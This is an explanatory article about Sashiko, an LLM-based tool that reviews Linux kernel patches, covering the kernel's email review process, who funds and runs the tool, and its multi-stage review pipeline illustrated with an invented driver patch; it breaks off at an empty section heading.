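# The Sashiko AI code-review tool in Linux kernel development

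## What is Sashiko, and how does the kernel review code?

Sashiko is an open-source program that reviews proposed changes to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. It uses a large language model (LLM), an AI model that reads and writes text and code. Google pays for a public service that runs Sashiko to monitor the kernel's mailing lists, review the changes developers post there and publish comments on them. Kernel developers use Sashiko only as a source of review comments. It cannot accept or block a change, and people still decide what goes into Linux.

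Roman Gushchin announced Sashiko on 17 March 2026 in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*. At launch, it covered every change sent to the main Linux kernel mailing list (LKML) and several other lists. According to the project's description, it is named after a Japanese stitching technique for reinforcing worn cloth, sometimes with patches. Kernel developers also call a proposed change a "patch".

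### From an email to a release

Developers submit patches by email. For example, a developer might want the driver for a network card to set aside a second block of memory when the card starts up. Their email would explain the change and include the changed lines of code as plain text, so that reviewers can quote a line and write their objection underneath. If the work needs several steps, the developer splits it into a patch series, which is a set of patches sent together and meant to be applied in order. The Linux kernel documentation's *Submitting patches* asks for one logical change per patch and no more than about 15 patches at a time.

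The kernel is divided into subsystems, such as networking or memory management. Most have a maintainer (a developer who decides which patches enter that part of the code) and usually their own mailing list. Our developer looks up the networking maintainers in a file that comes with the source code, addresses the patch to them and the networking list, and by default copies LKML.

Other developers may then reply. According to the same guide, authors should expect comments within a week or so and answer every one, either by changing the code or by explaining why not. They send a changed patch out again as version 2, with a note on what is different. A satisfied reviewer can offer a "Reviewed-by:" line, a formal statement that they have examined the patch and know of no problem that should keep it out. Second versions are normal. Jakub Kicinski, a networking maintainer, reported in *netdev development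 stats for 7.0 (and some AI review thoughts)* (2026) that the average networking series went through 2.24 versions in the cycle that led to Linux 7.0.

At this point, Sashiko picks up the patch from the list, as any subscriber could, and its comments add to what the author may have to address. How much they count depends on the maintainer. Two days after the announcement, Jonathan Corbet (2026) reported in *Development tools* that some maintainers, including Andrew Morton, already expected authors to read and respond to Sashiko's reviews.

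Once a maintainer accepts a patch, it goes into the maintainer's tree, a separate copy of the kernel source that holds patches for the next release. Another tree, linux-next, combines the subsystem trees so that developers can find conflicting changes early. Every two or three months, a "merge window" opens for about two weeks, and the top-level maintainers ask Linus Torvalds to pull in the patches they have collected. Only Torvalds can merge patches into the mainline, the official version of the kernel. After the window closes, weekly test releases follow for six to ten weeks, during which Torvalds normally accepts only fixes, before the final release.

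Torvalds does not read every patch that goes into the Linux kernel. The kernel documentation's *How the development process works* reports that he directly chose 112 of the more than 9,500 patches in version 2.6.38, an old release. The rest came through maintainers he trusted, some of whom had pulled patches from other maintainers. Kernel developers call this the chain of trust. Under this system, most patches get a close reading only on the subsystem's mailing list, if at all.

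### The Fixes: tag

Suppose the driver patch has a flaw. If a later step of the start-up fails, the driver gives up and returns an error without releasing the new block of memory. Nobody notices on the list, and the patch goes into a release. Months later someone finds the leak and sends a second patch to repair it. That patch should carry a line like this one (also invented):

`Fixes: 3f9c1e07ab52 ("net: exampledrv: allocate a second receive buffer")`

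The string of digits and letters is the start of the identifier that git, the kernel's version-control system, gave to the earlier change that introduced the bug. The words in brackets are that change's one-line summary.

The Fixes: tag helps maintainers work out which released kernels need the repair. It can also be used to test code reviewers. A tester collects recent patches with the tag, shows the reviewer the original version of each change they fix, and checks whether the reviewer reports the bug that was later fixed. Gushchin's headline result, that Sashiko found 53% of the bugs in a set of 1,000, comes from such a test. Human reviewers had missed all of these bugs, since a bug caught in review on the mailing list never needs a Fixes: tag.

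The test covers only bugs that someone found, fixed and traced to their origin. It doesn't penalize false alarms, so a reviewer who flagged every line of every patch would score very well.

### Why reviewers are scarce

Gushchin and Brewer (2026) argue in *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system* that review, rather than writing code, has always limited the speed of large open-source projects. They have an interest in this view because they built a review tool, but the maintainers' own figures also support it.

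Kicinski (2026), in *netdev development stats for 7.1*, reported in April that the networking list was receiving an average of 150 patches per working day. Messages on the list were up 21% from the 6.18 cycle, to 318 a day, but the core networking maintainers committed only 1.6% more changes. Kicinski used 6.18 as the reference because the year's last release is usually the largest. Messages grew faster than commits partly because more of the senders were new, and newcomers need more help. There were 107 senders with no earlier commit in the kernel, up from 76 in the 6.18 cycle. The share of changes reviewed by someone from a different company than the author's fell to 42.9%, the lowest Kicinski had recorded.

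*Learning From Developers* (Lin, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) studied ten years of the memory management subsystem's mailing list, where yearly traffic grew from 17,108 emails in 2015 to 49,855 in 2025. In a sample of 1,633 patches from 2024, 53.2% had no review, and maintainers had responded to 23.2%. These figures probably overstate the problem a little, because a reviewer may answer a whole series in one email, and a maintainer may read a patch and apply it without replying. Most threads that got an answer got it within hours, and the discussion then ran to a median of nearly 11 replies. More worryingly, much of this work fell on a few experts. A shortage of expert reviewers is slow to fix, since it takes years to learn a subsystem well enough to review it.

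The volume has kept rising since. Linux 6.16, released in July 2025, contained 14,639 changes from 2,057 developers, 310 of them first-time contributors (Corbet, *Some 6.16 development statistics*, 2025). Linux 7.3, released on 18 October 2026, contained 18,765 changes from 3,021 developers, 807 of them new (Vaughan-Nichols, *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever*, 2026). That is 28% more changes and more than twice as many first-time contributors in little over a year. The merge window for 7.4 then brought in another 19,671 commits (Slashdot, *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History*, 2026).

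Coding assistants are an obvious possible cause of the large number of patches in Linux 7.4, but Torvalds was less sure that they explain all of it. Another possible factor is that people expect 7.4 to be a long-term release, which receives fixes for longer than usual, so contributors hurry to get their work in (Rudra, 2026, *Linux 7.4's Merge Window is Huge*). At least one kernel reviewer has stepped down. *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* (Tom's Hardware) attributes the departure to the number of submissions, many of them poor AI-written ones, and the lack of people to handle them.

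### The automatic checks that came before

Kernel developers have long used programs for part of this work. The leaking driver patch is a fair test of what each kind of program can do.

The simplest is checkpatch, a script that authors should run before they post. It looks for violations of the kernel's coding style and some common mistakes, and sorts the results into errors, warnings and points that need thought. According to the official guide, it does not replace human judgement. If the spaces and line breaks in the driver patch are correct, checkpatch will pass it despite the leak.

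Build bots compile posted patches for many types of processor and many kernel configurations, which would be too tedious to do by hand. They reliably catch patches that break the build on hardware the author doesn't have. Some also start the kernel and run tests. Our patch compiles, however, and an ordinary test on a working network card never runs the branch that handles a start-up failure.

A static analyser examines source code without running it and searches for patterns associated with bugs. It has a real chance of catching a common one, in which a function allocates memory and doesn't free it when exiting early. But the same pattern is often harmless, such as when another function frees the memory later. Reporting every instance therefore produces many false alarms, while reporting only the clear-cut cases misses many bugs. Lin and colleagues found that many of the existing analysers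 had high false-positive rates, needed annotations specific to one kernel version, or checked only a narrow range of problems.

Fuzzers run the kernel and try to break it. The best known for Linux is syzkaller, which generates sequences of system calls (the requests that programs make to the kernel), keeps those that reach new code, and records any crash. A crash is much stronger evidence of a bug than an analyser's warning. But a fuzzer finds bugs only in code that it executes. Syzkaller mostly runs on virtual machines without the network card in question, and it mostly tests code after review, when the code is already in somebody's tree.

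By late 2025 the networking developers were running many of these checks side by side. Slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference (LPC, 2025) list build tests, style and error checkers, self-tests on virtual and real hardware, and AI reviews.

Lin and colleagues sorted a random sample of replies on the memory-management list, 20 for each year, and found that older review tools wrote 7.3% of them and people wrote the rest. The sample is small, and it undercounts the tools' contribution because a mistake that checkpatch catches on the author's own computer never produces an email. The largest group, 40% of all replies, concerned design, such as trade-offs, corner cases and the logic of the change. In one, a reviewer pointed out that a kernel function for ordering memory operations works only after atomic operations that both read and write a value, so the patch's author had to use a different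 function after a plain read. Code that breaks this rule still compiles and looks tidy, and it may run for months before it fails.

### What an LLM reviewer adds

A prompt is the written instructions or background knowledge that an LLM receives. An agent is an LLM that a program runs in a loop, so that the model can open a file or run a search and use the result to select what to look at next. A token is a unit of text, about the length of a short word, that providers use to measure and bill LLM usage. A false positive is a reported problem that does not exist.

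Sashiko is an agent in this sense, and it reviews each patch in several stages that ask different questions. It can start from the driver patch, look up the function that reserves the memory, look up what calls the driver's start-up code, and work out whether anything releases the block when start-up fails. It can do this without access to the network card and without triggering the failure. The networking developers had introduced another AI reviewer before Sashiko, and Kicinski wrote in February that it caught many valid problems, "especially in dreaded error paths", which is where our leak is.

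An LLM can also read ordinary language, so it can compare the author's description of a change with what the code does, which none of the older tools do. A maintainer can add a rule like the one about memory ordering by writing it in a prompt, whereas a static analyser would need new software. Gushchin asked maintainers for such guidance in the form of short lists of concepts that are hard to grasp from the code alone, saying these help the model find more bugs and raise fewer false alarms.

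Other AI tools also review kernel code. The networking reviewer used prompts that the kernel developer Chris Mason wrote, and Sashiko's prompts grew out of the same set. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reported that the kernel also uses AI review from Meta.

Gushchin concedes that tricky build failures and performance problems are very hard or impossible to spot by reviewing code, so the kernel still needs build bots and test machines. This kind of review is also expensive. One early Sashiko review, reproduced in Conffab's *Google Engineers Launch "Sashiko" For Agentic AI Code Review* (2026), used 1,795,946 input tokens and 2,506 output tokens to report a single problem.

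AI review is sometimes wrong. From a glance at internal graphs, Kicinski estimated that the earlier networking reviewer's output was "completely wrong or not worth reporting" about 13% of the time. That figure includes both false positives and complaints that were true but trivial. Both waste a maintainer's time, but only false positives can lead an author to break working code.

Unlike checkpatch, which prints the same list each time it checks the same patch, an LLM reviewer can give two different reviews of one patch. An LLM normally picks each token with some element of chance, and in an agent small differences grow, because a different guess early on can lead it to open a different file and investigate a different problem. Kicinski called this the main frustration with AI reviews up to then. Kicinski's understanding was that an agent has endless possible problems to look into, tries them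 in a somewhat random order, and stops long before it has tried them all. Mason had by then reworked the networking reviewer to gather the relevant code in advance and split the work among several agents. The order is still as random as before, but each run can examine more possible problems.

This affects how to interpret any accuracy figure for such a tool. A reviewer that finds half of a set of bugs might find the same half every time, so running it again would add nothing. Or it might have an even chance of finding each bug on each run, in which case a second run would bring the total to about three quarters. Real systems presumably fall somewhere in between. For the author of the driver patch, a review with no findings is weak evidence that the patch has no bugs, because the leak may be on a route the agent did not take.

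## Who built Sashiko, who owns it and who pays for it?

Roman Gushchin and colleagues at Google built Sashiko, the Linux Foundation owns the code, and Google pays for the public service. Others also had a large part in it, though headlines tend to credit Google alone. Chris Mason started the prompts and published them for anyone to use. The networking developers run a separate copy of Sashiko, which in April 2026 used Anthropic's Claude instead of Google's Gemini.

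### Before the launch

In June 2025 the kernel developer Sasha Levin gave a talk about using LLMs to help maintain Linux. *Supporting kernel development with large language models* (Corbet, 2025) describes two sorting jobs that Levin had given to LLMs. The first was to find fixes for the stable kernels, which are released versions that still receive them. Stable maintainers look through about 100 patches a day to find the five or ten that the older versions need. A tool called AUTOSEL compares each new change with similar ones from the kernel's history, has several LLMs vote on it, and passes the likely candidates to a person. The second job was to spot changes that fix security flaws, so that the kernel project can give those flaws public identifiers. Levin had also used an LLM to write a small patch for Linux 6.15, then reviewed and tested it.

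AUTOSEL and the security tool both sort changes that are already in the kernel. Someone in the audience asked whether LLMs could examine patches before maintainers merged them, as Sashiko now does. Levin agreed they could, but said it would be a huge job and that LLMs were still too expensive for it.

The networking developers' slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference in late 2025 link to Mason's public collection of review prompts, which has separate files for subsystems such as networking. Kicinski reported in February 2026 that the Linux 7.0 cycle, which ended that month, was the first in which the AI reviewer examined every networking submission.

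Another early user was BPF, the subsystem that lets people load small programs into a running kernel. Gushchin said in the March announcement that BPF developers already received AI reviews by email, a feature Sashiko still lacked.

Google's team had by then worked on Sashiko for several months. According to Conffab, they used it inside the company for some time before the launch to look for problems in kernel code. Some of the progress in this period came from Google's models rather than from the team's own program. In *Networking deletions for 7.1*, an April mailing list discussion, Gushchin (2026) recalled a big improvement when the team switched from Gemini 3.0 Pro to 3.1 Pro. Gushchin had found that adjusting the tool to report more bugs also produced more false positives, and thought the real answer was a better model.

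### The program and its owner

The program is the part of Sashiko that passes patches and code to an LLM and publishes the answers. Gushchin's team wrote it from scratch in the programming language Rust, mostly using Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding assistant, which edits files based on a programmer's description of a change in ordinary language. An LLM therefore wrote much of the program. The project still encourages contributors to write code this way, but those who change the AI-related parts must run several reviews with the new version before they submit it.

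Google transferred ownership of the project to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports Linux and many other open-source projects. The project's guide, the Linux Foundation's *Sashiko*, lists the copyright holders as the foundation "and its contributors". Outside contributors do not have to sign away their rights. They add the same "Signed-off-by:" line that kernel developers use to certify that they wrote the code or have the right to submit it.

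The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the program, including in a commercial product. If Google stopped working on it, other people could continue with the existing code, and the licence would allow this even if Google had kept the copyright. The transfer gave the program an owner that does not sell its own LLM and so has less reason to tie the program to one company's model.

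So far, Sashiko can use models from several providers. Gemini is the default, but the guide also gives instructions for Claude, GitHub Copilot, Amazon's and Google's cloud services, and any service that accepts requests in OpenAI's format. In principle, this last option includes models that people run on their own computers. The quality of the reviews can depend on the model, however, and at launch the team had tested Sashiko mostly with Gemini and only slightly with Claude.

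Corbet pointed out at the launch that Sashiko is an open-source system built on a proprietary model. He concluded that it "is not truly a free-software solution", though closer to one than what the kernel had before. This seems right for the public service, since nobody outside Google can inspect or repair the model, even though anyone can read the program and its prompts.

### The prompts

Mason's prompts are a separate project from Sashiko. Sashiko's team added its own multi-stage procedure for using them. Two tools can therefore share much of their kernel knowledge and still review the same patch differently, because they run their prompts in a different order or send them to different models.

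Some of this knowledge may end up in the kernel itself. Kicinski complained in February that AI reviewers rarely consulted the kernel's documentation, and disliked the idea of writing separate instructions for bots and people. In *docs*, a May series of ten patches that update old networking documentation, Kicinski (2026) hoped to start feeding these documents to the AI review tools instead of maintaining a separate collection. Changes to the reviewer's instructions would then go through the same mailing lists and maintainers as changes to the code.

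### The model and the computing

The public service used Gemini 3.1 Pro at launch and may since have moved to a newer version. In late November 2026, Mitchell (2026) wrote only that Sashiko uses "Gemini models" in *Google unveils Sashiko AI review tool for Linux kernel*. A newer model might do better, but the team measured Sashiko's headline result with 3.1 Pro, so that result doesn't show by how much.

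Google provides the model and the computers for the public service. Kernel developers pay nothing for these reviews and need no account. Corbet worried from the start that this support would end.

Anyone else who runs Sashiko needs access to an LLM and pays for its use. They also send the provider the patch and possibly large parts of the surrounding code and its history. This could matter to a company checking a driver for unannounced hardware, though it hardly matters for patches already on a public mailing list. The guide makes users responsible for having permission to share the code.

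### What a review costs

The early review that Conffab reproduced used about 1.8 million input tokens, or roughly 700 for every token of output. The ratio is high because the LLM reads a lot of code to produce a short comment. An agent also usually resends its earlier steps to the model with each new one, so the same text can count many times.

When Gemini 3 Pro, the version before 3.1 Pro, came out in November 2025, Google's published price was $2 per million input tokens, or $4 for requests longer than 200,000 tokens. Output cost $12 per million tokens, or $18 for the longer requests. At those rates the review would have cost between about $3.60 and $7.20, including less than five cents for output. Google discounts repeated input, so an outside customer could have paid less. One patch is weak evidence of the average cost, though, and a large or complicated patch could cost much more.

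Reviewing a patch with Sashiko costs a few dollars, less than paying an experienced engineer to look at it even briefly, but the number of patches makes the total large. Linux accepts more than 85,000 changes a year, according to a Google figure cited by Mitchell. Reviewing each of them once at $3.60 to $7.20 would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000 a year. The actual number of patches to review is higher, since developers post many of them more than once and maintainers never accept some of them. Google presumably pays less than its customers would, because it runs its own model on its own machines.

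Many employers share the cost of human review through their engineers' salaries, whereas whoever runs an AI reviewer pays the whole bill. This may be why Levin's objection about expense became less persuasive so quickly. LLMs may have become cheaper to use after June 2025, but large companies also offered to pay.

Individual developers can spend less by using Mason's prompts directly with a coding assistant. That was the advice on the networking list in April, when a Cisco engineer asked how to check patches before posting them. Kicinski (2026), in *Recommended local LLM-assisted review for netdev submissions?*, replied that Sashiko seemed to give better results, though not in every case, for people with paid API access to a model. Kicinski had also tried running Sashiko through command-line coding assistants and, in limited experiments, found this worse than using the prompts alone.

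### The networking developers' copy

The Cisco engineer had also asked whether Sashiko wrote the AI reviews then appearing on the networking list. Even regular contributors found this confusing. Earlier in April, Nicolai Buchwitz had proposed documenting Sashiko for networking contributors, but mistakenly linked to a review from the networking developers' own bot. Pinchart (2026), in *docs*, quotes the exchange, in which Buchwitz then said that the networking bot used Claude Opus and Sashiko used Gemini.

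By the end of the month the networking maintainers had their own copy of Sashiko, at a web address that belongs to their test system. Kicinski told the Cisco engineer that "Google's Sashiko runs on Gemini, ours runs on Claude".

That system, which has its own backing, used to run on Meta's computers. By February 2026 its operators had moved it to the netdev foundation's machines. The foundation, named after the networking list, is a sponsored organisation that pays for shared networking infrastructure. Nine developers, including Kicinski, sit on the foundation's technical committee. The LPC slides list the cost of the move as five times $10,000, presumably for five servers.

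It is less clear who paid for the Claude tokens in April. The Sashiko "about" page at the networking address says Google funds all the computing and tokens. But the page also says the service reviews everything sent to LKML, which describes Google's public service, not the networking copy. The networking developers most likely installed the program and left its standard text in place. If so, the page is poor evidence that Google was paying for a competitor's model.

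Running two copies helps because the models find different bugs. Kicinski observed in the April discussion with Gushchin that Gemini easily caught misuse of the kernel's functions for DMA, which lets a device read and write memory without going through the processor. Claude, OpenAI's Codex and a Meta model all missed these mistakes. Kicinski wanted to run Sashiko on all three major models and merge the results, but said the networking developers couldn't afford it.

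### Meta's part

On 18 August 2026, Kicinski wrote that the networking maintainers had secured enough LLM budget and access "to run reviews with multiple frontier models on each patch", and thanked Meta for it. Kicinski said that using several models removes some hallucinations, meaning problems that a model has made up, but also described the maintainers as "completely overwhelmed". davidgerard, a critic of the arrangement, posted part of the message. It accompanied the networking changes for Linux 7.3, whose many small AI-generated fixes were part of the load, according to Phoronix's *Linux 7.3 Network Changes Merged But Developers "Completely Overwhelmed" Due To AI/LLMs*.

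This message is also the basis for the October headline that the kernel "uses Meta AI for code reviews". Posch interpreted it as a budget for using Meta's own LLMs. Meta helped to provide money and access, but Kicinski did not name the models. They could well include Meta's, since Kicinski had evidently tried one by April, calling it "whatever the Meta one is called externally". Claude and Gemini are just as plausible, because Kicinski wanted to combine the major models.

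The headline is also too broad because it refers to the whole kernel. Meta helped with the reviews of networking patches, not with Google's public service. These reviews probably still used Sashiko and Mason's prompts, as they had in April, so Google and Meta may well have been paying separately to run the same program.

Meta has its own interest in helping, because a tool that saves networking reviewers time also saves its engineers time. In the 7.0 cycle, Meta's employees reviewed more networking changes than any other company's, narrowly ahead of Red Hat's.

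## How does Sashiko review a patch?

Sashiko applies a patch to a copy of the kernel source and has an LLM examine the change seven times, each time for a different kind of problem. Four more stages merge the results, discard unfounded complaints and write an email to the patch's author. An average review uses millions of tokens.

### Collecting and applying the patch

Sashiko finds new patches by scanning the mailing lists through NNTP, a newsgroup protocol, according to Ian Rogers (irogers), who helped the team behind the public service. It can also take patches from a local git repository. The Sashiko guide for version 0.2.5 lists experimental support for GitHub and GitLab too.

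Next, Sashiko applies the patch. An emailed patch usually shows only three unchanged lines on either side of each change, so the model needs the full source to see the rest of the function. When developers run Sashiko on their own computers, it makes a temporary copy of the repository and leaves their own files unchanged. The full service has settings for the location of a reference kernel repository, the number of simultaneous reviews and the use of git worktrees, which are extra working copies of one repository. Separate worktrees presumably stop simultaneous reviews from mixing up their patches. Applying a patch can fail if the author wrote it for a different tree.

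Here is an invented patch for a network card driver. The driver keeps a "ring" of memory blocks where the card puts incoming packets, and a user can change the number of blocks.

```
net: exampledrv: reject oversized receive rings

The card ignores ring sizes above its maximum, but the driver
reports success. Return an error instead.

@@ -212,6 +212,9 @@ static int exampledrv_resize(struct exampledrv *drv, u32 count)
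 	old_count = drv->count;
 	dev_dbg(drv->dev, "ring size: %u -> %u\n", old_count, count);
 
+	if (count > drv->max_count)
+		return -EINVAL;
+
 	exampledrv_stop_receive(drv);
 
 	new_ring = exampledrv_alloc_ring(drv, count);
```

The new lines, marked with a plus sign, introduce a bug that is easy to miss because the email doesn't show the whole function. Ten lines further up, outside the part shown, the function takes a mutex, a lock that only one thread of execution can hold at a time. It releases the mutex on its last lines. If someone asks for too large a ring, the function now returns early without releasing the lock, and the next thread that needs it waits forever.

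An experienced reviewer who opened the file would probably catch this bug, and a good static analyser might too. The example is useful because nobody can find the bug from the email alone. The results below are also invented, to show what each stage is for.

### Gathering the surrounding code

Sashiko's prompts tell the model to read the code around a change, according to an analysis by Brian Exelbierd that LWN summarised in *Exelbierd: What's actually in a Sashiko review?* Reading this code lets the model find the mutex, but it is also one reason why authors get reports of bugs that were there before their patch.

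The model can open files only by sending a request to the Sashiko program, which runs one of a fixed set of tools and sends back the result. For the ring patch, the model might first request all of `exampledrv_resize`, search for every other use of `drv->lock`, and then look up which functions call `exampledrv_resize`. It might also search the git history for the commit that introduced the lock, in case the developer explained in the commit message what the lock protects.

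Rogers gave "what locks are held by callers of this function?" as a typical question the model has to answer during a review. Most tools of this kind rely heavily on grep, a program that searches for text. Grep can find each line where `exampledrv_resize` appears, but it can't distinguish calls from other uses of the name. Sashiko can also use semcode, which analyses the structure of the source, so it can list a function's callers and compare git branches.

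Semcode does this with TreeSitter, a parser that reads source code without compiling it. Rogers considered replacing it with an analyser based on the Clang compiler but was unsure how that would handle the kernel's `#ifdef` blocks, which are compiled only in some configurations. A compiler-based tool normally processes one configuration at a time, and a bug may exist only in another. Drivers are also difficult for any search because the kernel reaches many of their functions through tables of pointers, so there may be no line elsewhere that calls the function by name.

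In the same discussion, a developer who posts as asb wanted Sashiko to build the kernel with and without the patch. The model could then write an input that triggers a suspected bug and send it to the patch's author. Rogers had seen Gemini write a patch and a test, run the test and add debugging messages, so the idea was realistic. But at launch Sashiko gave the model only a small set of tools, and none of the eleven stages in version 0.2.5 includes building or running anything. Its findings therefore rest on reasoning about the code, and the author still has to work out whether the failure can happen. That takes a minute for the ring patch but could take a day for a rare race between two processors.

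The operator's settings also affect how much code the model can consider at once. The sample configurations in the Sashiko 0.1.6 guide limit input to 950,000 tokens for Gemini and, to save money, 40,000 for Claude. The lower limit leaves room for the driver's main file but perhaps not for the networking code that calls it.

### What the prompts contribute

Sashiko uses generic prompts for all patches and additional prompts for particular subsystems. In *Re: Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* (2026), a reply in the discussion of the announcement, Gushchin divided this material into three layers:

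- knowledge about a subsystem, which any review tool could use;
- general instructions that several tools could share, such as how to judge the severity of a bug;
- the review protocol, meaning the stages and their order, which depends heavily on the tool and the model.

Gushchin wanted the subsystem knowledge to contain only facts, with no commands such as which tools to use or which other prompts to load. A fact like "the networking core always holds this lock when it calls a driver's resize function" would help any reviewer, but a tool without semcode couldn't follow the command "now run semcode to list the callers." His team came to this view after trying Mason's prompts in Sashiko with almost no changes and struggling to keep the program stable. Gushchin and Mason also used different models, tools and protocols, so they had no easy way to test whether a change that helped one of them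 would harm the other.

Gushchin wrote in April that the large models were almost certainly trained on the kernel's source code, so there is little point in explaining how a mutex works. Prompts should instead cover what has changed since the model's training ended and knowledge that is hard to get from the code or the documentation. His example was the outcome of a hallway conversation at the last conference.

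The flash-memory developers considered a rule of this kind when they discussed having Sashiko watch their mailing list. In *Sashiko to track linux-mtd*, Miquèl suggested that the team for SPI NOR, a type of flash chip, might have Sashiko check that patches for new chips come with a record from a script in the documentation. A patch without this record can be perfect C code, so only someone who knows the subsystem's customs would notice that it's missing. Miquèl didn't think the list should wait for such rules, since maintainers could add them later.

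The existing guides only partly match Gushchin's description of what prompts should do. Mason wrote in the same thread that the subsystem guides were "mostly AI generated", and agreed that people need to review such text very closely. An LLM can write a decent summary of how a subsystem's locks work, which may save the reviewing model some searching. But the summary can't include what was said in a hallway conversation unless someone supplies it. An error in a guide is worse than an error in one review, because the model may repeat it for every patch to that subsystem.

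Mason improved the prompts for BPF and several other subsystems by reading developers' replies to AI reviews and changing the prompts to prevent the same mistakes. Gushchin wanted to do the same for the rest of the kernel. This takes a lot of work, so Gushchin also planned for Sashiko to analyse the replies itself and perhaps adjust its own prompts with some human help.

### Seven ways of examining the patch

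The first seven stages all examine the same patch. The guide compares them to a team of specialised reviewers, but the stages normally all use the same model, so they have the same gaps in knowledge.

In stage 1, the model works out what the patch's author wants to achieve and whether the approach makes sense. It also checks for changes that break the UAPI, the interface through which ordinary programs use the kernel. Kernel developers try very hard not to break it, since people can't be expected to rewrite their programs for each new kernel. A program that always asks for an enormous ring used to get a success message, but with the ring patch it will get an error. The model could reasonably raise this as a concern.

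In stage 2, the model compares the code with the commit message, looking for missing pieces, side effects that the author didn't mention and misuse of other functions. According to its commit message, the ring patch returns an error for oversized rings. The code does this, but it also leaves the driver locked, which the message doesn't mention. The model may not spot this problem at this stage, because it has to read well beyond the changed lines to find it.

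Stage 3 traces the code in the order it runs. Typical problems are code that doesn't check whether a function failed, an error path that skips a necessary step, or an off-by-one error, where a limit is too high or too low by one. The model would check whether the new test should use "greater than" or "greater than or equal to". If the card accepts exactly `max_count` blocks, "greater than" is correct, and the model can rule out an off-by-one error. It would then follow the new `return` back to the caller and find that this path skips the line that releases the mutex.

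Stage 4 covers memory and other resources. It looks for leaks, double frees, in which code releases the same memory twice, and use-after-free bugs, in which code continues to use memory it has already released. By then another part of the kernel may have stored data there, which the code then reads or overwrites. Use-after-free bugs are especially hard to see when a timer or a queue of postponed work still holds a reference to the released memory, because the faulty access happens much later and in a different function.

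Our driver releases the old ring further down, so the model should check that nothing can still be receiving packets into it. But the new `return` comes before the driver allocates or releases any memory, so the model might dismiss it with the note "nothing to clean up at this point". The note would be correct about memory, but the driver still has to release the lock.

Stage 5 covers locking. A deadlock occurs when threads wait for locks that will never become free. In the textbook case, two threads each hold a lock that the other needs. The ring patch causes a simpler deadlock because the thread that holds the lock leaves the function without releasing it. To judge the severity, the model would look for other code that takes `drv->lock`. If the code that shuts down the card takes it, the computer may hang during shutdown.

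Stage 5 also covers RCU (read-copy-update), a technique that lets many threads read shared data without taking an ordinary lock. A thread changing the data makes a new copy, directs new readers to it, and waits for all earlier readers to finish before freeing the old copy. If it doesn't wait, a reader may still be using the memory when it is freed. Our driver doesn't use RCU, and the ring patch is an easy case, with one lock in one function. Gushchin says that complex locking problems are really hard even for the best current models, so when the locking is complicated, an empty result from this stage is weaker evidence that it is correct.

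In stage 6 the model looks for security flaws. It checks whether code can read or write beyond the end of a buffer, and whether it copies uninitialised memory to a program, which could reveal leftover secrets. It also looks for time-of-check to time-of-use races, in which an attacker changes a value after the kernel checks it but before the kernel uses it. This can't happen to `count`, because the function has its own copy. But if any user may change the ring size, any user can now freeze the driver with one request. If only an administrator may change it, the main risk is that an administrator triggers the bug by mistake.

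Stage 7 covers drivers and other code that controls hardware. The model checks that the driver uses the device's registers properly, sets up DMA correctly and moves the device between states in a permitted order. It also checks memory barriers, the instructions that stop a processor from reordering reads and writes in ways that would make the device malfunction. In the ring patch, the new test runs before the driver stops the receiver, so a rejected request leaves the card working as before and the model would report no hardware problem.

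### Why Sashiko examines the patch so many times

Sashiko checks for these problems in separate stages rather than asking for all of them in one prompt. Gushchin wrote in *Re: Stop false review statements* (2026) that current LLMs are bad at looking for several types of bug at the same time, and that once a model has seen a memory leak "it can't think anymore on e.g. locking issues". With separate stages, the model looks for locking bugs whether or not it has already found a leak.

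Gushchin said in a March reply that the multi-stage protocol raised the share of bugs Sashiko found by "almost 10%". It isn't clear whether this means percentage points or a relative increase. In the couple of months before the launch, the share rose from the low 30s to the low 50s, which Gushchin credited to better models, better subsystem prompts and the protocol. The protocol would account for about half of that rise in the first case and at most a quarter in the second.

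Dividing the work like this can produce duplicate findings, because some bugs belong to several categories. In the ring patch, the model might find the same missing unlock when it reads the commit message, follows the error path, checks the locks and considers an attack. A patch author would be justifiably annoyed to receive four versions of the same complaint.

### Turning concerns into a review

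Stage 8 merges duplicate concerns and groups overlapping ones. The four reports about the ring patch's lock become one, which can combine stage 3's route through the code with stage 5's list of affected functions. The concern about programs that request enormous rings stays separate because it would need a different fix.

In stage 9 the model compares the remaining concerns with those it dismissed in earlier stages. For the ring patch, the two conflict. The model noted after the memory stage that there was nothing to clean up at the early return, but reported after the locking stage that a lock needed releasing. The guide requires "concrete code-based conflict checks", so the model has to go back to the source. There it will find the call that takes the mutex above the `return` and no call between them that releases it, so the concern remains.

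The comparison can also rule out a false alarm. Suppose the model had reported a use-after-free because the driver releases the old ring, but had noted in another stage that the driver first stops the receiver and waits for it to finish. If the code confirms this, Sashiko can drop the report. A plausible but wrong argument could also lead it to dismiss a real bug, which is presumably why the model must check the code rather than choose the more convincing argument.

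Stage 10 verifies the remaining concerns, filters out false positives and estimates severity. Conffab reproduced an early review's summary, which counted problems as "critical", "high", "medium" or "low". Gushchin gave memory corruption and panics, in which the whole kernel stops, as examples of critical and high severity. A driver that hangs after one bad request might rate as high, or as medium if only an administrator can trigger the hang. The concern about enormous rings might be filtered out, since the old success message was untrue and the patch is meant to report an error instead.

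Verification is harder for a patch series. Suppose patch 2 adds code that takes a lock, and patch 4 adds the line that releases it. A finding that patch 2 doesn't release the lock would be correct for that patch alone, but patch 4 fixes the problem. The model therefore needs to compare the finding with the code after the last patch. The guide's list of stages doesn't include this comparison, though it would fit naturally in verification. The finding may still deserve a mention, because the kernel should build and run properly after every patch in a series, according to the kernel's guide to submitting patches. Otherwise, developers who test old versions to find where a bug began may land on a broken one.

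Stage 11 writes the report as a polite reply in the usual style of the mailing list, with comments below the lines that they refer to. For the ring patch, it might contain this:

```
> +	if (count > drv->max_count)
> +		return -EINVAL;

Does this return leave drv->lock held? exampledrv_resize() takes the
mutex near the top and releases it only at the end, so the next caller
that needs the lock would block forever. Could this set the error code
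and jump to the existing unlock path instead?
```

The author can check this claim by looking at two places in one file. Sashiko used most of the review's tokens to find them and rule out everything else.

### What changed since version 0.1.6

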